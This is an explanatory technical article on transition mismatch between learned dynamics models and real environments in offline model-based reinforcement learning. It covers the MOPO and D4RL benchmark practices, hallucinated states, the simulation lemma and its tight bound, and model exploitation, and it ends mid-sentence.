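# Transition Mismatch Between Learned Models and Real Environments in Offline Reinforcement Learning

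## How is a policy trained inside a learned model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior after observing the results of its actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, the offline dataset, without any further contact with the environment.

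Some offline methods first train a neural network on recorded data to predict the environment's next state, then train the agent on those predictions instead of in the real environment. This network, called a learned model, is never exactly right. A transition mismatch occurs when it predicts a different next state from the one the real environment would produce. An agent trained on the wrong outcome may be unprepared for the real one.

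### States, returns and the critic

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the vocabulary that the field uses. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment; for a simulated robot, that means the positions and speeds of its joints. An action *a* is what the agent does there, such as the torque it applies at each joint. The environment responds with a reward *r* and a next state *s'*, and the four items together (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s'*) make one transition. A policy π(*a*|*s*) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

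$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and 𝔼 stands for the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ, usually set slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the sum of discounted rewards behaves roughly as if it covered 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, which is called the effective horizon.

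Most of the methods that matter here train two networks side by side. The critic, or Q-function, estimates the return that follows from taking action *a* in state *s* and obeying the policy from then on. It learns by the Bellman update, which moves the estimate at one state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \, Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

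If a transition has a reward of 1 and the critic assigns a value of 50 to the next state and action, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. A training step reduces the squared difference between this target and the critic's current estimate for the transition's starting state and action. The other network, the actor, is the policy, and training makes it more likely to choose actions to which the critic gives high values. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which recurs throughout this literature, also gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random.

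The target on the right-hand side contains the critic's own estimate, and the update does not check whether the 50 was correct. If it should have been 30, the error passes into the estimate for the earlier state, and then into the estimate for the state before that.

### Learning from recorded data only

Trial and error is impossible in some settings. Levine and colleagues give medicine as an example: a clinician would hesitate to treat patients with a fully trained policy and would never use a half-trained one, but hospitals already have records of what physicians did and how the patients fared. Trial and error is less of a problem in automated dialogue, but every trial still needs a live human. A robot can practise safely enough, but it may need far more practice than time allows, and data from its earlier tasks could replace some of it. The policy (or mixture of policies) that produced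 the recorded data is called the behaviour policy, which in the medical example is the physicians' policy.

An ordinary critic does badly in this setting because of how the Bellman update chooses *a'*. The state *s'* comes from the dataset, but *a'* comes from the policy being trained, which may choose an action that the dataset doesn't contain for that state. The critic then has to extrapolate the action's value. Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, but the actor is trained to prefer actions with high estimates, so the overestimates end up in the targets. An online agent would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't collect that new data.

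Levine and colleagues illustrate the result with an experiment by Aviral Kumar and others, who ran SAC on recorded data from halfcheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's real return rose and then collapsed as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, so Levine and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

The most direct remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. This limits extrapolation, but it also limits improvement, since the behaviour policy may be poor. A learned model can instead supply a next state and a reward when the actor proposes an unrecorded action, which gives the critic something to train on. However, as Levine and colleagues point out, a critic that trains only on recorded transitions never has to evaluate a state from outside the data during training; only the actions can be unfamiliar. When a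 model supplies the next states, they can be unfamiliar too, or wrong.

### The usual procedure

Most model-based offline methods follow model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced for online training. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to recorded data, and its settings are fairly representative of common practice.

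The first step is to fit the model. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution, that is, a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate of the next state and for the reward. In practice the networks usually predict the change in state, *s'* − *s*, which keeps consecutive predictions close together. Training is by maximum likelihood. For a Gaussian whose coordinates vary independently, this amounts to minimising, over all recorded transitions and all coordinates *y*,

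$$\sum \left[\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2\right]$$

The first term penalizes the network's prediction errors, but less heavily where it has predicted a large variance. The second term keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere.

The recipe uses an ensemble of several networks, because a single network would give no sign of where it lacks data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives five to seven as the typical number. Yu and colleagues trained seven, each with four layers of 200 units, then measured their prediction errors on 1,000 transitions held out from the dataset and kept the best five. Janner and colleagues explain that the variance each network predicts accounts for noise in the environment, while the differences between networks reflect uncertainty that comes from scarce data. Many later methods turn one of these quantities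 into a penalty on the reward. The held-out transitions come from the behaviour policy, so errors on them measure how well the model predicts one step ahead on data like its training data, not how accurate it is wherever the new policy may go.

The algorithm then generates rollouts, which are sequences of imagined transitions. It draws a state from the offline dataset, the current policy picks an action, and one of the five networks, chosen at random, predicts the next state and reward. This repeats from each predicted state until the rollout is *k* steps long, and the algorithm stores the imagined transitions separately from the offline dataset. Yu and colleagues used a *k* of 1 or 5 on the standard benchmarks, where a full episode can last 1,000 steps. Such short rollouts limit how much errors can build up. Because they start from recorded states throughout the episode, the policy still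 trains on later stages, which it would miss if every rollout began at the start.

When a walking robot falls, the episode ends. The model does not have to learn to detect a fall, because the code for the main model-based methods takes that rule from the real environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. They kept the practice so that their results would be comparable, but they urge others to drop it because a real application would seldom come with such a rule. Benchmark results therefore understate, to an unknown degree, the effect a mismatch could have.

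The third step trains the actor and critic with SAC on a mixture of imagined and real transitions. In MOPO, each batch holds 256 transitions, of which 5%, or about 13, are real. These few real transitions seem to matter little. Yu and colleagues ran the recipe without a penalty on twelve datasets, using only imagined transitions in the batches. It scored higher than the 5% version on six of the datasets and came within one standard deviation of it on nine. The dataset still shapes training through the model and the starting points of the rollouts, but almost all the next states in the critic's Bellman updates are predictions.

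The algorithm then generates new rollouts with the improved policy and repeats. The online version would also collect new real transitions at this point and refit the model, so a policy that had come to rely on a faulty prediction would soon produce the data to correct it. The offline version does not refit the model, so the model's errors remain.

### The D4RL benchmark

Nearly all the numerical results in this literature come from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of offline datasets released with simulators for testing the trained policies. It covers mazes, robot hands, a kitchen, traffic and driving, but the model-based papers have mostly used its three locomotion tasks, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Halfcheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, hopper has one leg, and walker2d walks on two. All three earn reward mainly for moving forward.

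Each task comes with several datasets, which differ in who produced them:

- *Random*: one million transitions from a randomly initialised policy.
- *Medium*: one million transitions from a policy that SAC trained online, with the training stopped early.
- *Medium-replay*: everything the SAC agent experienced on its way to the medium level (some papers, MOPO among them, call this "mixed").
- *Medium-expert*: two million transitions, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

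The medium data are narrow because one policy produced all of them. The medium-replay data are far fewer but more varied because they record an agent that was still changing. This variety matters because a model can only learn the effects of actions that were tried. Yu and colleagues say the lack of varied actions is a likely reason for MOPO's weaker results on the medium datasets.

Raw returns differ widely between the three tasks, so D4RL converts them to a normalised score:

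$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns below, and the dataset sizes are from the original release.

| Task | Random return | Expert return | Return worth 10 points | Medium-replay transitions |
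|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 | 1,242 | 101,000 |
| Hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | 325 | 200,920 |
| Walker2d | 1.63 | 4,592.3 | 459 | 100,930 |

The "expert" is a well-trained SAC agent, so scores can exceed 100, and values of about 110 are common on the medium-expert data. The score uses the undiscounted return, whereas training maximises the discounted return.

Yu and colleagues compared plain MBPO, which has no offline safeguards, with SAC trained only on the recorded data. MBPO scored higher on eleven of the twelve datasets. On halfcheetah medium-replay, MBPO scored 47.3 and SAC scored −2.4. On hopper medium, both failed, with scores of 4.9 for MBPO and 0.8 for SAC. The learned model therefore helps a good deal, but it is not enough by itself.

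Fu and colleagues note that their benchmark does not explore environments with random transitions in depth, a limit directly relevant to transition errors. A model that does well on these robots has been tested where the same action in the same state leads to the same next state.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Most published results in offline reinforcement learning involved considerable contact with the environment, although offline training is meant to involve none. Every method has settings to choose, such as the rollout length, and the convenient way to choose them is to train several policies, run each in the simulator and keep the best. Fu and colleagues warned against this in 2020 and set aside separate tasks for tuning, but the practice continued. Yu and colleagues searched over rollout lengths and penalty strengths for each dataset and reported the best final performance.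 For two datasets, they went outside the search grid because other penalties worked better. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) describes tuning per dataset as still common, but uses one configuration for each group of tasks.

Jackson and colleagues argue most fully that this makes comparisons between methods unreliable. Papers differ in how many settings they try and how often they test each one, and they rarely report either figure, so a higher score may reflect a better method or just more tuning. They also argue that a method whose settings change from task to task is really a different method on each task. Many papers copy competing methods' scores from earlier publications, so any differences in tuning and code carry over into the comparison.

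Their remedy is to define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, and to count the test episodes. They trained 20 policies per algorithm and dataset with settings drawn from the range, then simulated a user who has eight of these policies and a limited number of episodes to find the best one. No algorithm won consistently across the nine datasets. The three model-based methods, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, did badly outside locomotion, where none ranked higher than sixth of ten and none beat behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. The papers that introduced these three methods had reported D4RL results only for the locomotion tasks.

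More testing did not always help, either. Among the policies that one algorithm produced on hopper medium, Jackson and colleagues found a cluster of "distractor policies", whose average was mediocre but whose best episode scored higher than those of the consistently good policies. The chance of choosing a distractor policy rose over the first few test episodes.

Their re-run scores for the locomotion tasks can differ greatly from the original ones. MOPO's score on walker2d medium-expert rose from 44.6 in the original paper to 110.0 in the re-run, while its score on walker2d medium-replay fell from 39.0 to 11.7. Revisions to the datasets since 2020 may account for part of this. Random variation between training runs is also large. On hopper medium, the re-run MOPO averaged 46.6 over five runs with a standard deviation of 51.1, so a ten-point lead on that dataset would mean very little.

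Tuning can even reverse the ranking of two algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms across 114 datasets and found that implicit Q-learning (IQL) outperformed the older batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) only after tuning.

In another experiment, Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's model and rollouts and replaced only the algorithm that trains the policy on them. The hybrid beat the earlier model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Because the model was unchanged, better predictions cannot explain the gain. Final scores alone cannot distinguish such a gain from one due to better predictions.

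## How can one wrong next state leave a policy in a state it cannot evaluate?

*Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the learned model predicts that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*₁, but the real environment produces *s*₂. If *s*₁ has a high value and *s*₂ a low one, the policy does worse in reality than it did in the model. The outcome is worse still if *s*₂ never came up in training, because the policy then has no sound estimate for any action it might take next.

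### The wrong turn and the bad guess

A small example shows the size of two separate losses. Let γ be 0.9 and let the actions at *s* bring no immediate reward. The model predicts that action *a* leads to *s*₁, worth 10, and that action *b* leads to a state worth 6. The policy takes *a*, because *a* is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and *b* is worth 5.4. The model is right about *b*, but *a* actually leads to *s*₂, where one available action is worth 0 and the other is worth 4.

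If the critic's estimates at *s*₂ are accurate, the policy takes the action worth 4, and its return from *s* is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Action *b* would have earned 5.4, so choosing the wrong action at *s* lowers the return by 1.8, which the policy cannot recover at *s*₂.

Suppose training never reached *s*₂, and the critic happens to value the worthless action at 12 and the good one at 3. The policy takes the worthless action and earns 0. Its total loss relative to *b* is 5.4, of which 1.8 comes from ending up in *s*₂, as before, and 3.6 comes from choosing the wrong action there.

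The second loss depends only on how the estimates rank the actions. If the critic had valued the worthless action at 30 and the good one at 40, its estimates would have been much further from the truth, but the policy would still have chosen correctly and lost only 1.8. In an actor-critic method, the deployed actor outputs an action directly, without using the critic, but its action at *s*₂ is also an extrapolation because training adjusts the actor only at the states it samples. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang et al., 2024) describes the agent's behaviour in such states as uncontrolled.

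The wrong transition at *s* can also make the policy choose badly in an earlier state where the model is accurate. For example, the policy might have a choice between moving to *s* and taking an exit worth 7. The critic values the move to *s* at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the policy moves to *s*. In reality, the move is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 if the critic is accurate at *s*₂, and nothing if it isn't.

A mismatch does not always lower the return. If *s*₂ were worth 8, *a* would still beat *b*. If the model had underrated *a*, the policy would have taken *b*, and the loss would have gone unnoticed. Overrating and underrating have different effects because a policy trained to maximise its return tends to choose the actions that the model overrates. This is called model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) makes the strong claim that a policy planning in a model finds and exploits exactly the transitions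 on which the model is unreliable. How often that happens on the standard benchmarks is disputed, but the selection effect follows from the maximising.

An offline policy gets no new experience to correct it, so it makes the same mistake every time it passes through *s*. It also may not recover from a single bad step, because a poor action in *s*₂ can lead to another state that training never covered. Mao and colleagues note that the drift away from the dataset can grow with each step.

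### When an impossible state becomes a training target

So far the critic correctly valued *s*₁ at 10, and the only error was predicting that *a* leads there. Another kind of harm arises during training if *s*₁ cannot occur at all.

In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) studied this in Dyna, a 1990 design in which an agent updates its value estimates on both real and model-generated transitions. They call a predicted state "hallucinated" if it corresponds to no real state of the environment. The agent can never visit such a state, so no real experience ever updates its value, which depends on how the critic was initialised and how it happens to generalise from other states. A Bellman update can still use this arbitrary value as a target for the value of a real state. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards those of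 simulated states gets in the way of learning a good policy.

They first tested it in Borderworld, a grid in which the agent moves north, east, south or west and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. A border that the agent cannot enter surrounds the grid. A network that has learned from thousands of ordinary moves that going west reduces *x* by one may well apply that rule beside the border, and so predict a position inside it. The researchers built this flaw into an otherwise perfect model and set all the initial values high.

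With an initial value of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, walking into the wall has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The true value of a state ten moves from the goal is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so walking into the wall looks more than twice as good as heading for the goal. The agent can learn from real experience that it did not move, but that experience can't lower the value of the border state, because the agent never gets there.

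The experiment is informative because it compares two ways of using a model. A successor model predicts the next state, and the update moves a real state's value estimate towards that of the predicted state. A predecessor model predicts the previous state, and the update moves the predicted state's estimate towards that of a real one. If the predicted previous state is impossible, the update is mostly wasted.

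Jafferjee and colleagues ran five variants, all with the same flaw in the model. Both variants with a successor model could move the value estimates of real states towards those of simulated states. So could a predecessor variant that chained several backward predictions, because the chaining made simulated states into targets. These three improved briefly and then stalled. After 100,000 steps, their value estimates were high for the real states next to the border, although only the goal gave any reward, and the agents headed for the wall. The two variants that used only real states as targets learned faster than ordinary Q-learning, which uses no model. Since the model's errors were of the same kind in all five variants, the failure came from how the algorithms used its predictions.

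Borderworld was designed to trigger this mechanism, so it shows only that the mechanism can happen. The original paper also tested the variants on three standard small tasks, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Puddle World (navigation) and Catcher (a simple catching game). The models were networks trained on real transitions, and random initial weights gave some states high values and others low ones. The three vulnerable variants did worse than Q-learning on all three tasks. The two safe variants reached the best policy on Cartpole after about 5,000 real steps, while Q-learning had not reached it after 20,000.

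A longer revision of the paper weakens this somewhat. It adds a test closer to the offline setting, in which the model was trained in advance on 100,000 transitions and then frozen, although the agent still gathered its own real experience. The vulnerable variants again fell behind Q-learning on Catcher and Puddle World, but two of the three beat it on Cartpole. One of the safe variants did worse than Q-learning on Puddle World, probably because it spreads value information slowly. The variants evidently differ in more than their targets. The role of hallucinated states on these tasks is also inferred from learning curves, which do not show which predictions were impossible.

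The revision also tested models that keep learning from new experience, and the overall pattern stayed much the same. Jafferjee and colleagues point out that new experience corrects only errors that lead the agent to try an action. If a hallucinated value is too low, the agent avoids the action, and the model never gets the transition that would correct the error. An offline model gets no new data to correct either kind of error.

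*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predicted states that cannot exist from real states that the agent can't reach from where it is now. In the paper's test environment, an agent crosses a grid of lava traps to collect a sword and a shield and then fight a monster, and it cannot drop either item. An image of the grid with no agent in it shows an impossible state. A state in which the agent has no sword is real, but an agent that already holds the sword can never return to it.

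The second kind of error is harder to detect because the critic may have trained on the predicted state many times and have an accurate value for it. Checking whether that state resembles the data would then miss the error. In the opening example, *s*₁ can be familiar and correctly valued, and the model can still be wrong to predict it after *a*.

To deal with both kinds, Zhao and colleagues trained an extra network to estimate how many steps the agent would need to reach a predicted state. When the agent was unlikely to reach the model's predicted next state in one step, the algorithm discarded the update. Over 20 training runs, this brought Dyna's value estimates closer to the optimal ones and clearly improved its performance. Because the filter was the only change, this is stronger evidence that bad targets caused the harm than the comparison of Dyna variants. But the filter learned while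 the agent kept interacting with the environment. Offline, it would have to learn about unrecorded actions from the same data that left the model wrong about them.

### The routes into unfamiliar states

At deployment, a policy can end up outside the data for several reasons, and a faulty model is involved in only some of them. Mao and colleagues define the problem formally. It exists if there is a state *s* that the learned policy visits with positive probability density in the test environment and whose density in the offline dataset is zero. They and Zhou and colleagues list much the same causes:

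- *Unfamiliar actions.* The policy does something that the behaviour policy would not have done in that state. Zhou and colleagues give the example of three roads. The behaviour policy usually takes the top road, occasionally the bottom one and never the middle one. A policy trained on its data learns to avoid the bottom road but has nothing to go on for the middle one, so it sometimes takes it and ends up in unfamiliar territory.
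- *Unseen starting states.* The real environment starts an episode somewhere that the dataset doesn't cover.
- *Chance.* In a random environment, a familiar action in a familiar state can have an outcome that no one recorded.
- *Changed dynamics.* Wind, a person in the way or some other disturbance pushes the agent off course. Zhou and colleagues treat this as outside the scope of offline model-based training, since the data come from an environment that did not yet behave this way.

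Transition mismatch is most closely tied to unfamiliar actions, because the policy relies on the model to predict where they lead. It can also involve chance events. If an action leads to disaster once in 5,000 tries on average, a dataset with 1,000 tries has about an 82% chance of containing no disasters, and a model fitted to it would have little reason to predict one.

In the D4RL locomotion tasks, the physics is deterministic and the standard tests add no disturbances, so policies leave the data mainly by taking unfamiliar actions. Mao and colleagues plotted the states visited by policies trained on the halfcheetah medium-expert dataset and estimated the states' values with a separate agent trained online until it stopped improving. Policies trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, or TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the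 recorded actions, tended to reach states outside the data with extremely low values. Neither method trains in a learned model, so policies can leave the data without any errors in predicted transitions, and a perfect model would not remove every failure of this kind.

### Where the critic has no training

Whether *s*₂ is unfamiliar depends on what the critic trained on, which can be recorded transitions alone or recorded transitions and rollouts. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this difference using two conditions that a Bellman update must meet for its target to be reliable. Training must update the critic at states like the next state *s'*, and at those states it must do so for actions like the policy's next action *a'*.

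A critic that trains only on recorded transitions has usually trained on the states that its targets use, but often not on the actions. In rollouts, the current policy or a recent version of it chooses the actions, so the critic trains on the kind of actions that its targets will use. But rollouts are short, and some predicted states appear only as the last state of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The critic uses their values in its targets without ever updating them.

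The table compares the two critics on the cases that matter for a wrong transition.

| State and action | Critic trained on recorded data only | Critic trained mostly on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded state, recorded action | Updated with the real outcome | Updated, mostly with predicted outcomes |
| Recorded state, new action that the policy prefers | Not updated | Updated with the predicted outcome |
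| Unrecorded state that rollouts pass through | Not updated | Updated with predicted outcomes |
| Unrecorded state that only the real environment produces | Not updated | Not updated |

The state *s*₂ belongs in the last row. The model doesn't predict it after *a*, and if no other rollout passes through it either, imagined data doesn't train the critic there. The third row shows that an OOD state can still be evaluated. Rollouts can leave the region that the dataset covers, and the critic trains on the states they pass through, so it may have a well-trained estimate for an OOD state. If the policy reaches such a state at deployment, it has at least been trained for the outcomes that the model predicts.

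That preparation depends on accurate predictions. If the model is wrong about what follows an OOD state, the critic can be consistently and confidently wrong there, whereas an untrained critic would only be unreliable. Rollouts that pass through impossible states also waste training on states the policy will never reach. A model therefore shrinks the region where the critic is untrained, but the values learned there have not been checked against the real environment.

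Neural networks generalise, so the critic's estimate at a state it wasn't trained on isn't necessarily bad. If *s*₂ differs from a well-covered state only slightly in one joint angle, the estimate may be good and the actor's choice sensible. The 12 and 3 in the worked example are more plausible when *s*₂ is far from everything in the training data or just across a sharp boundary, such as the one between a robot that is about to fall and one that isn't.

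### The same policy in two worlds

A single wrong transition also changes everything that comes after it. To describe the whole effect, Zhou and colleagues use the visitation distribution, which they call the transition occupancy measure. For a policy π in an environment with real dynamics *T*, it is

$$\rho_T^{\pi}(s,a,s') = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t=s,\; a_t=a,\; s_{t+1}=s')$$

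where the probability is that of the policy making this particular transition at step *t*. The (1 − γ) in front makes the discounted weights add up to 1. The policy's expected discounted return is then the average reward under this distribution, divided by (1 − γ). Replacing *T* with the learned model *M* gives a second distribution, ρ<sub>M</sub><sup>π</sup>, for the same policy.

Policy-model inconsistency is a difference between these two distributions that also changes the policy's return. The policy visits different states in the model than in reality, which would be harmless if both paths gave the same return. In the worked example, the policy's return is 9 in the model but either 3.6 or 0 in reality.

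The formula also gives the share of the distribution that one mismatch can affect. Suppose an episode begins at *s*, and the model predicts a move to *s*₁ when the real next state is *s*₂. With γ = 0.9, this first transition has a weight of 0.1, and the later transitions, which follow from different states, carry the remaining 0.9. If the two paths never meet again, the model's distribution and the real one have nothing in common, although the model made a single mistake. If the mismatch comes after 20 correct transitions, 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the total weight can differ. At the more common γ of 0.99, the figure is about 82%. These figures are upper limits, because in practice the paths may well rejoin, particularly in a running gait that repeats itself.

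A third distribution describes the offline dataset, which the behaviour policy generated in the real environment. Many checks on a model compare its rollouts with this dataset, but Zhou and colleagues argue that a good match does not make the policy consistent. For hopper medium-expert, they plotted the transitions in the dataset, those that the policy makes in the model and those that it makes in the real simulator. With both MOPO and MOBILE, a later method that penalises uncertain value estimates, the imagined transitions overlapped well with the recorded ones, but in the simulator the policy also reached a region outside the data.

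The overlap is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because short rollouts from recorded states would stay close to the dataset even with a mediocre model. The plots, which cover one dataset, show that the policy behaved differently in the two settings but not why, since they do not identify which wrong transitions, if any, led to the unfamiliar region. Nobody could make these plots offline, because their real transitions come from running the finished policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed their training method to narrow the gap without measuring it directly.

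## How much harm can small transition errors do?

In the examples so far, the harm came from one badly wrong prediction. A learned model is more often slightly wrong almost everywhere, and a policy may pass through hundreds of these small errors in one episode. The standard result on how much harm they can do is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002 in work on exploration. It bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment, given the model's largest one-step error.

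### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures one-step error by the total variation distance between two distributions over next states, the real one *T* and the model's *T̂*:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\left|\,T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\right|$$

The total variation distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the real environment moves a robot to state A with probability 0.90 and to state B with probability 0.10, and the model predicts 0.89 and 0.11, the distance is 0.01. Let *d* be the largest distance over all states and actions. For simplicity, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them exactly. With discount factor γ, every value then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

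The proof takes one policy and writes its value at a state as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, once with the real state-to-state probabilities *P* under that policy and once with the model's *P̂*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)\right]V(s')\;+\;\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\left[V(s')-\hat V(s')\right]$$

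The first sum is the harm from a single wrong step. At most a share *d* of the probability is in the wrong place, and the best and worst states differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most *d*/(1 − γ). The second sum is the gap that already exists at the next state, which is at most Δ, the largest gap at any state. Hence Δ ≤ γ*d*/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the classic bound:

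$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other reflects the number of later steps that one error can affect. With γ = 0.99 and *d* = 0.01, the bound is 99, and the maximum possible is 100. With *d* = 0.02, the bound is 198, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum.

### Only the first wrong step counts

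Lobel and Parr (2024) found in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the lemma's classic proof counts the same error more than once. The proof adds a new misplaced share *d* of the probability at every step, so after enough steps the total misplaced probability exceeds 1.

A way to avoid this is to imagine running the policy in the real environment and in the model side by side, from the same starting state. The chance events are arranged so that the two runs move to the same next state as often as possible, a device that probability theorists call a coupling. Two distributions at a total variation distance of *d* overlap in a share 1 − *d* of their probability, so the runs stay together for one more step with probability at least 1 − *d*, and for *t* steps with probability at least (1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>. While they are together, they earn the same rewards. Once they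 part, the worst case is that one run earns 1 at every later step and the other earns 0. The expected gap is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-d)^t\right]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}=\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)}$$

Lobel and Parr's proof tracks the overlap between the two state distributions instead of pairing up runs, but the quantity (1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup> is the same. Replacing 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup> with *td* in the sum gives exactly the classic bound. At *d* = 0.01 and step 200, *td* is 2, which is impossible for a probability. The probability that the runs have parted by then is at most 87%.

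The table gives both bounds for γ = 0.99, where the largest possible gap is 100.

| Error per step, *d* | Highest chance that the runs have parted by step 100 | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 990 | 90.8 |

The two bounds nearly agree when *d* is much smaller than 1 − γ. For larger *d*, the classic bound keeps growing in proportion to *d*, but the tight one levels off below 100.

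No smaller bound can hold in general, because a simple pair of environments reaches this one. Each has one state with a reward of 1 per step and another with no reward. In the first environment, the agent always stays in the rewarding state, whose value is 100 at γ = 0.99. In the second, the agent has a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to the state with no reward, and the value of the rewarding state is only 50.3. The first environment could be a model in which a robot never falls, and the second the reality, in which it has a 1% chance of falling at each step. Lobel and Parr point out that the error acts like extra discounting. Discounting at γ = 0.99 already works as if the episode had a 1% chance of ending at each step, and a 1% error roughly doubles that chance.

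The lemma compares one policy in two environments. Offline training is riskier because it picks the policy that is best in the model. The model may underestimate the return of the truly best policy and overestimate that of the chosen one, each by the full bound, so the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by up to twice the bound. For *d* = 0.01, twice the tight bound is 99.5, which guarantees almost nothing. For *d* = 0.0001, it is about 2.

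### When the model ranks policies the wrong way round

A gap in value does no harm if it is the same for every policy. A model that undervalues every policy by 10 still leads to the right choice among them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation by order instead of size. For a given reward function and a given set of policies, a real environment *T* and a model *T̂* are exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

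$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

The earlier example of *s*₁ and *s*₂ meets this definition, since *a* is better than *b* in the model but worse in reality. Joar Skalse and others had defined reward hacking in the same way in 2022, but with two reward functions instead of two transition models.

The main theorem applies to any rich enough set of policies. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a sufficiently small change in the action probabilities. Unless all policies really are equally good, a model must reproduce the real ranking on such a set exactly, score all the policies the same, or reverse at least one pair. A simplified model that gives equal scores to some policies that really differ in value, but not to all policies, must therefore also rank a worse policy above a better one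 somewhere in the set.

The argument depends on how the return changes when the policy changes slightly. In a finite environment, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the gradients of the real return and the model's return point in different directions at some policy, then some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. Taking one small step along that change and one small step against it gives two policies whose ranking in the model is the reverse of their real ranking. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way throughout the set. Because both returns are ratios of polynomials, this agreement then extends to all policies, and the two rankings are identical.

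The result still holds when restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It can fail for a finite list of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no general condition that makes a finite list safe. The paper's counterexample is a two-state task with three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order. This task has no imperfect but safe model only because no model can get the order wrong, so it gives little reason to distrust finite lists.

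The theorem guarantees only that a reversed pair exists, and the two policies in it may differ by as little as a millionth of a point. It doesn't imply that training will choose the worse one. A model can reverse many pairs and still have the same best policy as the real environment.

### The safe horizon

The same paper adds a tolerance ε to separate harmless reversals from harmful ones. The model and the environment are ε-exploitable only if one of the two policies is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. This requires the two policies' gaps between model value and real value to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one gap must exceed ε. If the tight simulation bound is at most ε, no such pair can exist.

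For a tolerance of 1, which is the most that a single step can pay, the resulting limit has a simple form. Writing *h* for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the tight bound becomes *h*(*h* − 1)*d* / (1 + (*h* − 1)*d*). Setting this equal to 1 and simplifying leaves (*h* − 1)²*d* = 1, so the longest safe horizon is

$$H = 1+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

An error of 0.01 allows 11 steps, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91. The usual γ of 0.99, with its 100 steps, needs an error of about 0.0001. For a general tolerance the formula is

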